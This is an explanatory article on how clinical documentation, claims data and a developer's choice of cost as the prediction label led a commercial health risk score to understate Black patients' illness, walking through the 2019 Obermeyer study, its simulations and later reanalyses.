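# How the Collection and Documentation of Health Data Can Bias Risk Predictions by Race

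## How health records become risk scores

A health risk score is a number, computed from a patient's past data, that predicts a later outcome, such as a hospital stay, a death or the next year's medical bills. Public insurance programs in the United States use these scores to pay health plans more for sicker members. Hospitals and clinics use them to rank patients and choose the few who will get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites an industry estimate that commercial risk-prediction tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

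A risk score can favour one racial group over another even if its developer leaves race out of the inputs. Whether it does depends largely on the records it is based on and on what the developer trains the model to predict. Most of those records are created during billing and treatment by people who are rarely thinking about prediction.

Denise Carter, an invented patient, is 58, works in a warehouse and has insurance through her employer. She has diabetes and high blood pressure. In March she sees her family doctor about swollen ankles.

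### The chart and the bill

The doctor measures Denise's blood pressure at 152 over 94, renews two prescriptions and orders a blood test, because swollen ankles in someone with diabetes can be a sign of failing kidneys. On her way out, Denise mentions that she has been taking her pills every other day to make them last.

Part of this goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's care that a hospital or practice keeps. The doctor decides which part, and writes mainly for whoever treats Denise next. Her blood pressure has its own field. The doctor may enter the remark about the pills as free text, or may be running late and leave it out. Zozus, Richesson and colleagues (2015), in *Acquiring and Using Electronic Health Record Data*, point out that local habits heavily influence what an EHR contains, so another clinic might record the same visit differently.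 An EHR also covers only the care provided by the hospital or practice that keeps it. An analyst who finds no entries for some period therefore cannot tell whether the patient went elsewhere or got no care, according to *Strengths and Limits of Claims and EHR-based Data Sources*, a set of slides from Sentinel System, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety network.

A billing clerk turns the visit into a claim, with codes for diabetes, hypertension and the office visit. The two diagnosis codes come from a standard list called the International Classification of Diseases. Claims data are the records of diagnoses, procedures and payments that providers send to insurers. The clerk fills in the claim to get the practice paid, so analysts can trust some fields more than others. ResDAC's *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021), a guide to data from the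 public programs Medicare and Medicaid, gives the rule of thumb that a field that affects payment will be of better quality than one that does not. Denise's blood pressure reading of 152 over 94 doesn't affect payment and isn't on the claim. The insurer will get a bill for her blood test but not the result.

A large advantage of claims over the EHR is that they follow a patient from one provider to the next. But as ResDAC notes, they record care received and not care needed, and a condition has to be diagnosed before it can appear in them, although hypertension, depression and diabetes often go undiagnosed. If Denise had put off the visit because she could not afford to lose a day's pay, her claims for that spring would look like those of a woman with nothing wrong.

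The suspected kidney disease is a harder case. Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg (2016) explain in *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance*, a primer for the Society of Actuaries, that doctors sometimes enter the code for a disease they are only checking for, called a "rule-out" diagnosis. Some developers therefore ignore a diagnosis until a second visit or a laboratory record confirms it. This removes false diagnoses but also misses people who have the disease and never come back. Where payment rises with the score, however, providers have a reason to record diagnoses more fully. Hileman and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that the scores of people in private Medicare Advantage plans were 6 to 16 percent higher than those of comparable people outside them.

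### The dataset and the label

The next winter, an analyst at a company that sells risk scores puts Denise's claims into a table with those of several million other people, one row per person. Her row lists her age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions, and the cost of her care. These columns are the features, the inputs a model uses to make its prediction. The analyst, who has never spoken to Denise or her doctor, decides which columns to keep and how to group thousands of codes into a manageable number of conditions.

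Researchers call this secondary use. In a clinical trial, a protocol fixes beforehand what staff will measure, how and on which day, but nobody wrote one for Denise's row. Zozus and colleagues warn that the further a team is from the original data collection, the more room there is for misunderstanding and lost information, and that coding alone removes context. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) quotes an expert who described a good chunk of the datasets in use as a "by-product", with labels that staff had applied to understand the patient rather than for research.

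The developer must then choose a label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. For the commercial tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the features came from one year's claims, with race excluded, and the label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost is convenient because the claims already record it in dollars for every patient. The claims contain no single number for health, and no one measure of it would satisfy every doctor. So the developer uses cost as a proxy for health, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one.

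### The arithmetic of a score

Hileman and colleagues describe the usual method. The developer divides each person's annual cost by the average cost, so that 1.0 means average spending and 0.1 means a tenth of it, and then fits a linear regression:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a feature, often 1 if the person has a certain condition on file and 0 if not. Each b is a weight, estimated from the costs of past patients. With invented weights, Denise might get 0.30 for being a woman in her late fifties, 0.60 for diabetes and 0.20 for hypertension, for a total of 1.10. If the average member costs $6,000 a year, the model predicts $6,600 for her. Adding a confirmed code for kidney disease to her record might add 0.70, raising her score to 1.80 and her predicted cost to $10,800, even though her kidneys are the same with or without the code.

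Such a score is an average over people with the same features, so it gives little information about any one of them. Hileman and colleagues give two ranges for how much of the variation in cost models explain when they use one year's record to predict the next year's cost. They report 12.9 to 21.3 percent in one passage and 20 to 30 percent for most models in another, and attribute both ranges to a 2007 study by the Society of Actuaries. Either way, most of the variation is unexplained. Much of that is due to chance events, such as car accidents, that nobody can predict from last year's claims. But the primer also lists differences in access to care as a cause, and access may not be equal across racial groups.

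There are several ways to test a score for bias. The most useful one here is calibration, the property that people with the same score have, on average, the same actual outcome, whatever their group. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average, Obermeyer and colleagues write the condition as

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

To check calibration by race, an auditor could take everyone who scored 1.10, wait a year, and compare the average Y of the Black patients with that of the white patients. The result depends on which outcome the auditor uses for Y. The 2019 study found that a score was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for sickness. This problem is called label choice bias, and it occurs when the predicted quantity differs from the intended one by an amount that varies between groups. In 2016, Hileman and colleagues made a milder version of this point,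 cautioning that a model designed for one outcome, such as death, may not suit another, such as spending.

### The decision about extra care

Denise's score now goes back to her health system, which runs a care management program that provides extra nursing, appointments and coordination for a small number of patients with complex needs. A care manager might phone her every week, find out about the pills and get her a cheaper prescription. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's 2015 *Care Management Issue Brief* advises practices to identify patients likely to benefit from such intensive help, because for some it would change little. Nurses' time is expensive, and a program that enrolled everyone would give each patient little help.

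Ideally, the health system would estimate how much each patient would gain from a program. This is difficult because it requires estimating what would happen to the same person with and without the program. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. The health system therefore uses need as a proxy for benefit, and the developer of the score usually uses cost as a proxy for need. Doctors and patients often don't know about either substitution.

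At the hospital in the 2019 study, the program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrollment. For those above the 55th, the primary care doctor received some background data and a request to consider the program. Suppose Denise's score of 1.10 puts her at the 75th percentile. Her doctor gets the request, one among many, and has to remember a remark from last March that may not be in the chart. With a score above the 97th percentile, she would have been identified automatically, whether or not her doctor remembered the remark.

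This kind of ranking has also become part of ordinary primary care. *Using advanced primary care management services codes G0556, G0557 and G0558*, a billing guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists what a practice must do to receive monthly Medicare payments of $15.20 to $107.07 per patient at 2025 rates. Among other things, the practice must sort its patients by risk, using diagnoses, claims or other electronic data. The rule doesn't specify which outcome to predict.

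### Two meanings of documentation

Writers on this subject use the word "documentation" for two things. Clinical documentation is what staff record about a patient, such as Denise's blood pressure, the query about her kidneys, and the remark about the pills if it made it into the chart. Dataset documentation is a written account of how someone made a dataset, what it contains and what it is fit for. A useful account of the table containing Denise's row would explain whether the diagnosis codes include rule-outs, whether "cost" means the full price of care or only the insurer's share, who filled in the race column, and how the analyst handled people who joined the plan halfway through the year.

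Health records can be good even when the dataset's documentation is poor, and vice versa. A hospital may keep excellent charts but release them as a dataset with no explanation of the columns. A curator may also carefully describe a dataset that is missing half the patients' illnesses. A better description would at least warn users about the missing illnesses, but it would not recover the data.

Healthsheet is a questionnaire for documenting health datasets. Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google Research adapted it from a general questionnaire, *Datasheets for Datasets*, using interviews with 21 experts. A model card similarly documents a model, briefly describing the model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

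### The claim about deliberation and documentation

In the introduction to their paper, Rostamzadeh and colleagues assert that limited ethical and social deliberation during data collection can "exacerbate unfair racial biases in healthcare predictions". Their only citation for this claim is the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The first of their three research questions is whether the current state of health data documentation could hinder equitable research and practice.

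That study only partly supports the assertion. It traced the bias to the choice of label, which a developer makes after doctors and clerks have collected the data for their own purposes. It did not compare data collected with and without ethical deliberation, or examine dataset documentation. One could call the choice of cost as the label a failure to deliberate, and perhaps Rostamzadeh and colleagues meant it that way. But this is an interpretation, and it places the failure after data collection.

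The claim that health data can bias risk predictions by race has several parts, and evidence for one part does not establish the others. To show that errors and gaps in the data differ by race, researchers need to compare the records with a more accurate source, such as patients' own answers or a laboratory test. Even with perfect records, a score could mislead if the developer chose a bad label, which is the outcome the score is built to predict. Testing the label requires the scores, data on that outcome, and a separate measure of health for the same people.

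The effect of missing ethical review is harder to establish because, although finding out whether anyone reviewed a given data collection is fairly easy, it is much harder to know whether reviewers would have noticed the problem or had the power to change anything. Missing dataset documentation does not change Denise's score. Any harm it does comes from keeping people from discovering what is wrong with the score or from leading them to misuse the data, so the evidence has to come from cases where that happened.

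## The 2019 study of a cost-based risk score

Obermeyer and colleagues compared a cost-based score with the actual health of almost 50,000 primary care patients at a large academic hospital. In *Science* in October 2019, they reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although the two groups' later care cost about the same.

### Inside a commercial tool

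Companies that sell risk scores usually don't disclose how their models work. An outsider can still collect a tool's scores and compare them by race, but explaining a difference is much harder than finding one. If an auditor finds that Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score, the model may predict its target badly for Black patients, perhaps because the training data included few of them. Or it may accurately predict the wrong target. These problems have different remedies, but an auditor can't tell which one is present from scores and medical charts alone.

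Obermeyer and colleagues could test the tool for racial bias because the hospital's data contained the insurance claims the tool used, the scores it produced, and the patients' later costs and illnesses. The team also knew which outcome the manufacturer had trained the model to predict. Researchers rarely have such access. Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author, told Chakradhar (2019), *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, that researchers know little about algorithms already in large-scale use because they don't see them from the inside. The team had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete, and no confidentiality agreement limited what it could publish.

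### The patients and the comparison

The sample consisted of patients covered by the hospital's risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015. Under such a contract, a hospital gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs, so it has a reason to look for patients who are about to become very ill. The sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The study analyzed their data by patient-year, or one person's data for one calendar year, with 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. The patients were about 51 years old on average, and all had insurance, 71.2 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

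On average, the Black patients were sicker than the white patients but had only slightly higher risk scores. They were almost three years younger, yet had 1.90 active chronic conditions each, 58 percent more than the white patients' 1.20. Uncomplicated diabetes affected 22 percent of the Black patients and 8 percent of the white patients, and kidney failure affected 7 percent and 3 percent. The Black patients' care cost an average of $8,442 a year, 12 percent more than the $7,540 for white patients. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients.

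In the main analysis, the team compared the tool's score, computed from one year's claims, with patients' health and costs in the following year. It took two measures of health from the electronic health record. The first was the number of active chronic conditions, which medical researchers often use to summarize how ill someone is. The second was a set of laboratory results and vital signs that indicate how severe the most common conditions are. Costs came from the claims.

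A count of conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count makes those patients look healthier than they are, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. Laboratory values depend less on a doctor's judgment, but they exist only for patients who got the test.

The care management program itself could also have distorted the comparison. The hospital used the score to decide whom to consider for the program, so if the program quickly improved people's health, some high-scoring patients would look healthier than their scores implied. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, a 2023 paper on models trained with imperfect labels, raises the related objection that the audit assumed the same relationship between the proxy and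 the real outcome whether or not a patient received the intervention. It argues that ignoring differences in that relationship can make a model less reliable. The objection is fair in principle, but only 1.3 percent of the patient-years in the sample belonged to people in the program, so the program could explain little of a gap that runs across the whole range of scores.

### Sicker at the same score

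At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent between patients with the same risk score. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score across the whole range of scores.

At equal scores, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs than white patients. Their systolic blood pressure (the first of the two numbers in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They had higher creatinine, a sign of worse kidney function, and lower hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), which indicates more severe anemia. Obermeyer and colleagues also report higher LDL cholesterol. This is the least striking of the five differences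 because it appears only at equal scores. Across the whole sample, the averages were almost identical, at 103.0 for Black patients and 103.4 for white patients.

To convey the size of these gaps, the article extrapolates from earlier trials and long-term studies to express two of them as differences in death rates. The blood pressure difference would correspond to a 7.6 percent difference in mortality from all causes, and the HbA1c difference to 30 percent. The team didn't count deaths among the hospital's patients.

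Black patients had more diagnoses on file than White patients with the same score, and their blood pressure and diabetes were also under worse control. The severity measures matter because milder cases could have offset the larger number of diagnoses, making the equal scores accurate.

### The same cost at the same score

The racial gap between patients with the same score nearly vanished when the team compared costs instead of illness. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients' costs were 3 and 4 percent higher in these two comparisons, so the tool did not underestimate their costs by much.

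An auditor who had only the claims data would have seen this result but not the one for illness, and would probably have reported that the tool was fair.

Both results can be true only if equally sick Black and white patients generate different costs, and the team found that they do. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year on average. Patients with the same number of conditions may have different illnesses, so the team also held the specific illnesses constant, which reduced the gap to $1,144. Chicago Booth's *How Racial Bias Infected a Major Health-Care Algorithm*, an article from Mullainathan's university, reports that when a Black patient and a white patient each generate $5,000 in costs, the Black patient is sicker on average.

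Black patients cost $902 a year more than white patients on average, but $1,801 less than equally sick white patients. The team's conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), attributes this to two opposing effects. Black patients had a heavier and different burden of disease, which raised their costs, but they received less spending for any given set of conditions. If equally sick patients had cost the same regardless of race, the extra illness would have made Black patients roughly $2,700 a year more expensive than white patients (902 + 1,801), but the score reflected the $902 difference.

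Mullainathan told Chakradhar that nobody could have assumed the direction of the bias. If American health care serves Black patients poorly, one would expect them to be sicker, and a tool designed to identify sick people should flag more of them. The tool flagged somewhat more Black patients, but far fewer than their illness would justify.

### Why equally sick patients might cost less

Obermeyer and colleagues did not test what causes the $1,801 gap. They offer explanations from earlier research and sort them into two groups.

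Some of the reasons have to do with poverty. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the reason. But an insured person may still live far from a clinic, have no car, be unable to leave a job or a child, or not know that a symptom needs attention. Black patients are more likely to be poor, so these obstacles would affect them more as a group.

Other causes have to do with race itself. Doctors may discriminate against Black patients or, as psychological studies have found, misjudge their pain or intelligence. Patients may distrust the health system, and some researchers trace part of that distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The article gives most weight to a trial in Oakland, California, which randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor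 accepted noticeably more of the preventive care the doctor recommended. Because the assignment was random, poverty can't explain the difference.

Black patients had lower costs than white patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. In the raw averages, they made 4.31 outpatient visits a year against 4.94 for white patients, and 0.35 emergency visits against 0.19. This pattern suggests that Black patients were getting less routine care and more treatment in a crisis, though the raw figures also reflect how much sicker they were. It fits less well with the idea that they needed less care.

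This evidence doesn't show how much of the $1,801 spending gap is due to poverty and how much to race, or how much is due to patients' choices and how much to doctors'. The score is biased regardless, because anything that lowers one group's spending at a given level of illness will lower that group's scores. But the causes matter a great deal to a hospital that wants to close the gap in care as well as the gap in scores.

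### The swapping simulation

The study's most widely repeated result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure comes from a simulation, and its meaning depends on how the simulation works.

The procedure starts with the group that the tool actually selected, everyone above the 97th percentile, and keeps the number of places fixed. It then goes through these steps:

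1. Take a white patient whose score is just above the cutoff and a Black patient whose score is just below it.
2. Compare how many chronic conditions each has.
3. If the Black patient has more, give that patient the white patient's place.
4. Move on to the next pair, and stop when the two patients at the margin are equally sick.

If the white patient has three conditions and the Black patient has five, the Black patient takes the white patient's place in the program. With each swap, the next white patient in line has a higher score and tends to be sicker, while the next Black patient has a lower score and tends to be healthier. The swaps end when the white patient is no longer the healthier of the two. If the program had 1,000 places, the number held by Black patients would rise from 177 to 465, and 288 of the 823 white patients would lose theirs. The study repeated the exercise at other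 cutoffs, and the Black share rose at every one above the 50th percentile.

The simulation thus measures how far the original ranking departs from a particular standard of fairness, that the last Black patient and the last white patient admitted to the program should be equally ill. Developers could not deploy it as a product because it requires each patient's race, which the tool excludes, and counts illnesses from the year that the score is supposed to predict. It also allows only Black patients to enter from below the cutoff, so a white patient with six conditions and a low score stays out however many swaps take place.

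The 46.5 percent figure is therefore the Black share of the patients who would be selected, not of the hospital's sickest patients, although Chakradhar describes it roughly that way. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, refers to raising "the fraction of black patients enrolled". A reader could conclude from this that 46.5 percent of Black patients would receive help, which is also incorrect. When the team trained new models on other labels, the Black share of the top 3 percent reached 26.7 percent at most, so a health system that changes its label should not expect to reach 46.5 percent.

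Fewer than half of the patients whom the tool identified automatically can have ended up with a care manager. About 3 percent of patients lie above the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic identification, but only 1.3 percent of the sample was in the program, so this holds even if no one with a lower score joined. The article's abstract nevertheless refers to patients "receiving additional help", and in an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said that the top few percent automatically got in.

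### Whom the program enrolled

Doctors helped decide which patients entered the program. Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund interview that the health system ran the tool three times a year. Doctors reviewed the patients referred to them and ticked those they thought needed help, while nobody considered the bottom half of the ranking. Doctors know things that claims don't contain, so they might have corrected the score's mistakes by picking out the sicker patients.

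To see whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the people who joined the program with those who would have joined under four simple rules, each filling the same number of places. "Predicted health" means the number of active chronic conditions that one of the team's own models predicted.

| How the places are filled | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
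|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second row is the natural benchmark. It shows the result of choosing patients at random while keeping the actual enrollment rate at each percentile of the score. The group actually enrolled was 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent under random selection. The article concludes that doctors "redress a small part" of the bias. Even this may overstate their effect, because the reported P value for the difference is 0.83, so chance could easily account for it.

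The last column is even stronger evidence against the idea that human judgment will correct a bad score. People in the program had 3.3 percent of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, about the same as the 3.4 percent expected from the lottery. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have nearly doubled that figure, to 6.4 percent, and raised the Black share of enrollees to 26.9 percent. The data therefore contained the information needed to find sicker patients, but enrollment did not reflect it.

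Enrollment depended on administrative conditions as well as doctors' judgment. These conditions included which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and whether insurance coverage had been continuous. Some patients presumably declined to enroll. The simulated rules ignore all of these factors, so the comparison tests the whole enrollment process rather than the quality of any doctor's judgment.

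Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 19.2 percent of the program, so they were overrepresented relative to their numbers. But they were underrepresented relative to how sick they were, as the bottom row of the table indicates. An audit that only checked whether Black patients got a proportionate share of places would have missed this.

### How far the findings reach

All the detailed results come from one hospital and one tool. An academic hospital with risk-based contracts isn't typical of American health care, and the study excludes people without insurance, who may face the largest gap between the care they need and the care they get. After the team reported its results to the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. Obermeyer later told the Commonwealth Fund that his group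 had worked with several insurers that used similar tools, and that every cost-predicting algorithm it examined there was biased. Those insurers had approached the researchers, so they aren't a random sample, and he gave no figures. In PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, Mullainathan called it inconceivable that other companies' algorithms were free of the problem. He was stating an expectation, but a reasonable one, because any model that predicts cost accurately will have the same flaw wherever equally sick groups receive unequal spending.

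The main comparison covers only Black and white patients. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) argued that the same bias would affect any population with a gap between the care it needs and the care it gets, and named poorer, rural and less educated patients. The mechanism makes this plausible, but the 2019 study did not test it.

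The team's racial categories were also cruder than the two columns of results suggest. The team used hospital records of how patients identified themselves. It counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, including people who also gave another race or ethnicity. It then excluded patients who identified with some other group, such as Hispanic, and counted everyone who remained as white. The team acknowledges that this prevents any study of people with more than one identity. The method could also count a Black patient as white if the hospital's record didn't include that the patient was Black. Such errors would usually shrink the measured gap by making the two groups look more alike.

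Another limit is that the study did not measure harm to patients. It measured who was sick and whom the tool selected, but it did not follow the patients whom the tool passed over or estimate how much the program would have helped them. Obermeyer testified that choosing cost as the target "caused untold harm", and it may have, but the size of that harm is unknown.

Estimates of how many people such tools affect vary widely, partly because they cover different sets of tools. The January 2019 conference abstract gives a figure of over 70 million people in the United States for this one algorithm. The *Science* article cites an industry estimate of 200 million for the whole class of commercial risk-prediction tools. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer gave a figure of 150 million for the family of algorithms that work like this one. All three figures count people who receive a score,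 not people who enter a program or miss out on one because of the label.

Other researchers cannot rerun the study on the original records because those records are protected health information. The team instead released its code and a synthetic dataset. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel used this dataset in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) to study which inputs a cost model should leave out. They explain that its variables are artificial but approximate the statistical relationships in the real ones. Outsiders can therefore check the team's methods and try new ones, but the accuracy of results from the synthetic data depends on how closely it approximates those relationships.

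In the most informative of these later analyses, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined where the gap in illness comes from. A score can underestimate Black patients' illness in two ways. It may underestimate the illness of very sick people of every race, and Black patients may be overrepresented among them. Or it may treat a Black patient and a white patient differently even though they are alike in everything that predicts illness. A single average for each group mixes the two. To separate them, the researchers converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and sorted the synthetic patient-years into "pockets" of similar records. They found no detectable error overall, but the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented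 in that third, and within it the score still underestimated their illness more than it did white patients' illness.

Both explanations therefore seem to hold, at least in the synthetic data. A cost-based score would serve the sickest patients of either race poorly. It would disadvantage Black patients more, both because more of them are very sick and because the score underestimates their illness more than that of similar white patients.

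## Why an accurate cost prediction understates need

The study found that Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs, but that the Black patients were sicker. The second result follows from the first if less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

### The algebra

Let H be the number of chronic conditions a patient has, and C the cost of that patient's care in the following year. Suppose that each condition adds b dollars to the expected cost and that a Black patient costs d dollars less than an equally sick white patient:

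white patients: E[C | H] = bH

Black patients: E[C | H] = bH − d

Now take everyone with a particular score. Let H_W be the average number of conditions among the white patients in this set and H_B the average among the Black patients. Their average costs are bH_W and bH_B − d. A score that is calibrated for cost in both groups makes these averages equal, so

bH_W = bH_B − d, which gives H_B − H_W = d/b.

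Suppose each additional condition raises cost by $2,000 (b, an invented figure) and Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients with the same number of conditions (d, rounded from the $1,801 gap in the 2019 study). White patients with a predicted cost of $8,000 have 4.0 conditions on average. Black patients with 4.0 conditions would cost $6,200, so those who cost $8,000 have 4.9, a difference of 1,800/2,000, or 0.9 conditions.

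The gap does not depend on how precise the score is. Even if a developer added millions of patients and used a more powerful model, the gap would still be d/b as long as the score stayed calibrated for cost. For a group whose care costs more than others' at the same level of illness, d is negative, and a cost label overstates the group's need.

The derivation assumes that each condition adds the same amount to the cost of Black and white patients, that d is the same for the mildly and the severely ill, and that anything else affecting cost averages out equally for the two groups at each score. None of these assumptions holds exactly. In the 2019 data, Black patients had 0.70 more conditions on average, and that extra illness would have added roughly $2,700 a year if equally sick patients had cost the same. b would then be about $3,900 and the gap just under half a condition, but the actual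 gap at the 97th percentile was a full condition. The dollar difference was therefore probably larger among the sickest patients. If Black patients instead cost a fifth less than equally sick white patients, the gap in illness would grow with the score. White patients with four conditions would then cost the same as Black patients with five, which is close to the 3.8 and 4.8 in the study.

### Leaving race out of the inputs

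The manufacturer excluded race from the tool's inputs. In the example above, this could have given equally sick patients equal scores. Suppose a model's inputs include the number of conditions each patient has and nothing that hints at race. If 12 percent of patients are Black, the model will predict 2,000H − 216 for everybody, because $216 is 12 percent of $1,800. These predictions would be wrong about cost, though, since Black patients would cost $1,800 less than white patients with the same score.

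The real tool did not make that mistake. At equal scores, Black patients' costs were within a few percent of white patients' costs, so its other inputs must have carried much of the same information. Past spending was probably one of them. Denise Carter, who takes her pills every other day, fills half as many prescriptions as she should. A model that uses last year's pharmacy bills will predict lower costs for her next year, whatever her race, and it will do the same for any group that gets less care than it needs. Autor (2025) states the general point formally in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides. A label can be right on average across all patients and still be too low for Black patients and too high for white patients. A model can learn this pattern without seeing race if its inputs predict race.

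Adding race to a model that predicts cost can make it understate Black patients' health needs even more. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows this using the synthetic data that Obermeyer's team released. The researchers first trained a linear model to predict cost without race. At the same score, white patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who looked only at cost would conclude that the model overestimated Black patients' costs, and might add race as an input to correct this. Adding race evened out costs at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

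Other inputs can do similar damage. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a result about when to leave one out. Let Y be the true outcome, such as need. Let X be the inputs already in the model, Z the input under consideration, and Ŷ the prediction of the label that uses both. If each model predicts the label as well as its inputs allow, then

(error with Z) − (error without Z) ≥ −2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)],

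where both errors are mean squared errors in predicting Y. Suppose that among patients who are alike on X, those with higher predictions tend to have less need. The covariance is then negative, the right-hand side is positive, and the model is worse at predicting need with Z than without it. In the simplest case, a developer should drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the label but falls with the true outcome.

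The team tested the idea on the same synthetic data with two models that predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic variables, including race. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Because the team removed past costs and demographics together, the comparison doesn't show how much each removal contributed. The rule is also hard to apply, because a developer who already knew how every input related to need would have little reason to predict cost.

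### Two tests for bias

Obermeyer and colleagues used two tests that are easy to confuse. One of them, the test for calibration bias, requires one score and one outcome. The commercial tool roughly passed this test for cost but failed it for illness.

The test for label choice bias compares two models. The developer trains one to predict Y and the other to predict Y′, keeping everything else the same, and gets the scores R and R′. The developer then picks a threshold t that marks off a high-risk group of similar size under each score, and checks whether

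P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t).

If the two shares differ, the choice of label changes the racial makeup of the group that gets help. Judging which label is closer to need requires something beyond this test, either a separate measure of need or an argument about what the program is for.

Mhasawade and colleagues offer a stricter definition that does refer to the true outcome. They call a label biased if Black and white patients with the same prediction still differ on the true outcome, even when the prediction of that label is the best possible and uses race as an input. Cost is biased in this sense in the worked example, where a perfect cost model leaves a gap of 0.9 conditions.

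### Three models with different labels

For the second test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own three models on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. All three used the same method and excluded race. The team trained them on two thirds of the sample and evaluated them on the remaining third.

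The table shows what the top 3 percent of patients under each model accounted for.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. In a program with 1,000 places, that would mean 267 Black patients instead of 141.

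Patients selected by the chronic conditions model accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those selected by the total cost model. This is a drop of more than a quarter, so the article's description of the models' performance as notably similar is generous. But the selected patients' share of chronic conditions rose by about two fifths, from 10.5 to 14.8 percent, and their share of avoidable costs hardly changed. The drop was therefore mostly in spending that the program had little chance of preventing.

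The team's own cost model also selected a smaller share of Black patients than the commercial tool (14.1 percent versus 17.7 percent). The team fitted its model to this hospital's patients, while the manufacturer used a national dataset. The team's model might well reproduce local differences in spending more closely, although the two models may also differ in other ways.

### The manufacturer's test of a combined label

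When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer's team then suggested keeping the same patients, inputs and training process, and changing only the label, to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

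This result is the best evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because the label was the only part of the model that changed. It also came from the company's own system and covered far more patients than one hospital could provide.

The 84 percent figure calls for caution because it is a reduction in a total for the whole dataset, and the article doesn't report how the racial makeup of the selected patients changed or how much weight the index gave to health. The reduction was also measured by counting illnesses, and the new label included a prediction of health. If that prediction was based on chronic conditions, as seems likely, the company was partly testing the model against what the model had been trained to predict. A test against laboratory results or later deaths would have been more independent. The result also came from an experiment, which the article calls a first step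 toward a better product.

### Measurement and problem formulation

Economists and computer scientists had described parts of this problem before 2019. Obermeyer and colleagues cite Passi and Barocas for the idea of "problem formulation", which means turning a vague goal into a variable that a model can predict from a given dataset. For example, "find the patients who need more help" might become "predict next year's claims in dollars". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces label bias to practical compromises made at this stage and uses the health cost case as an example.

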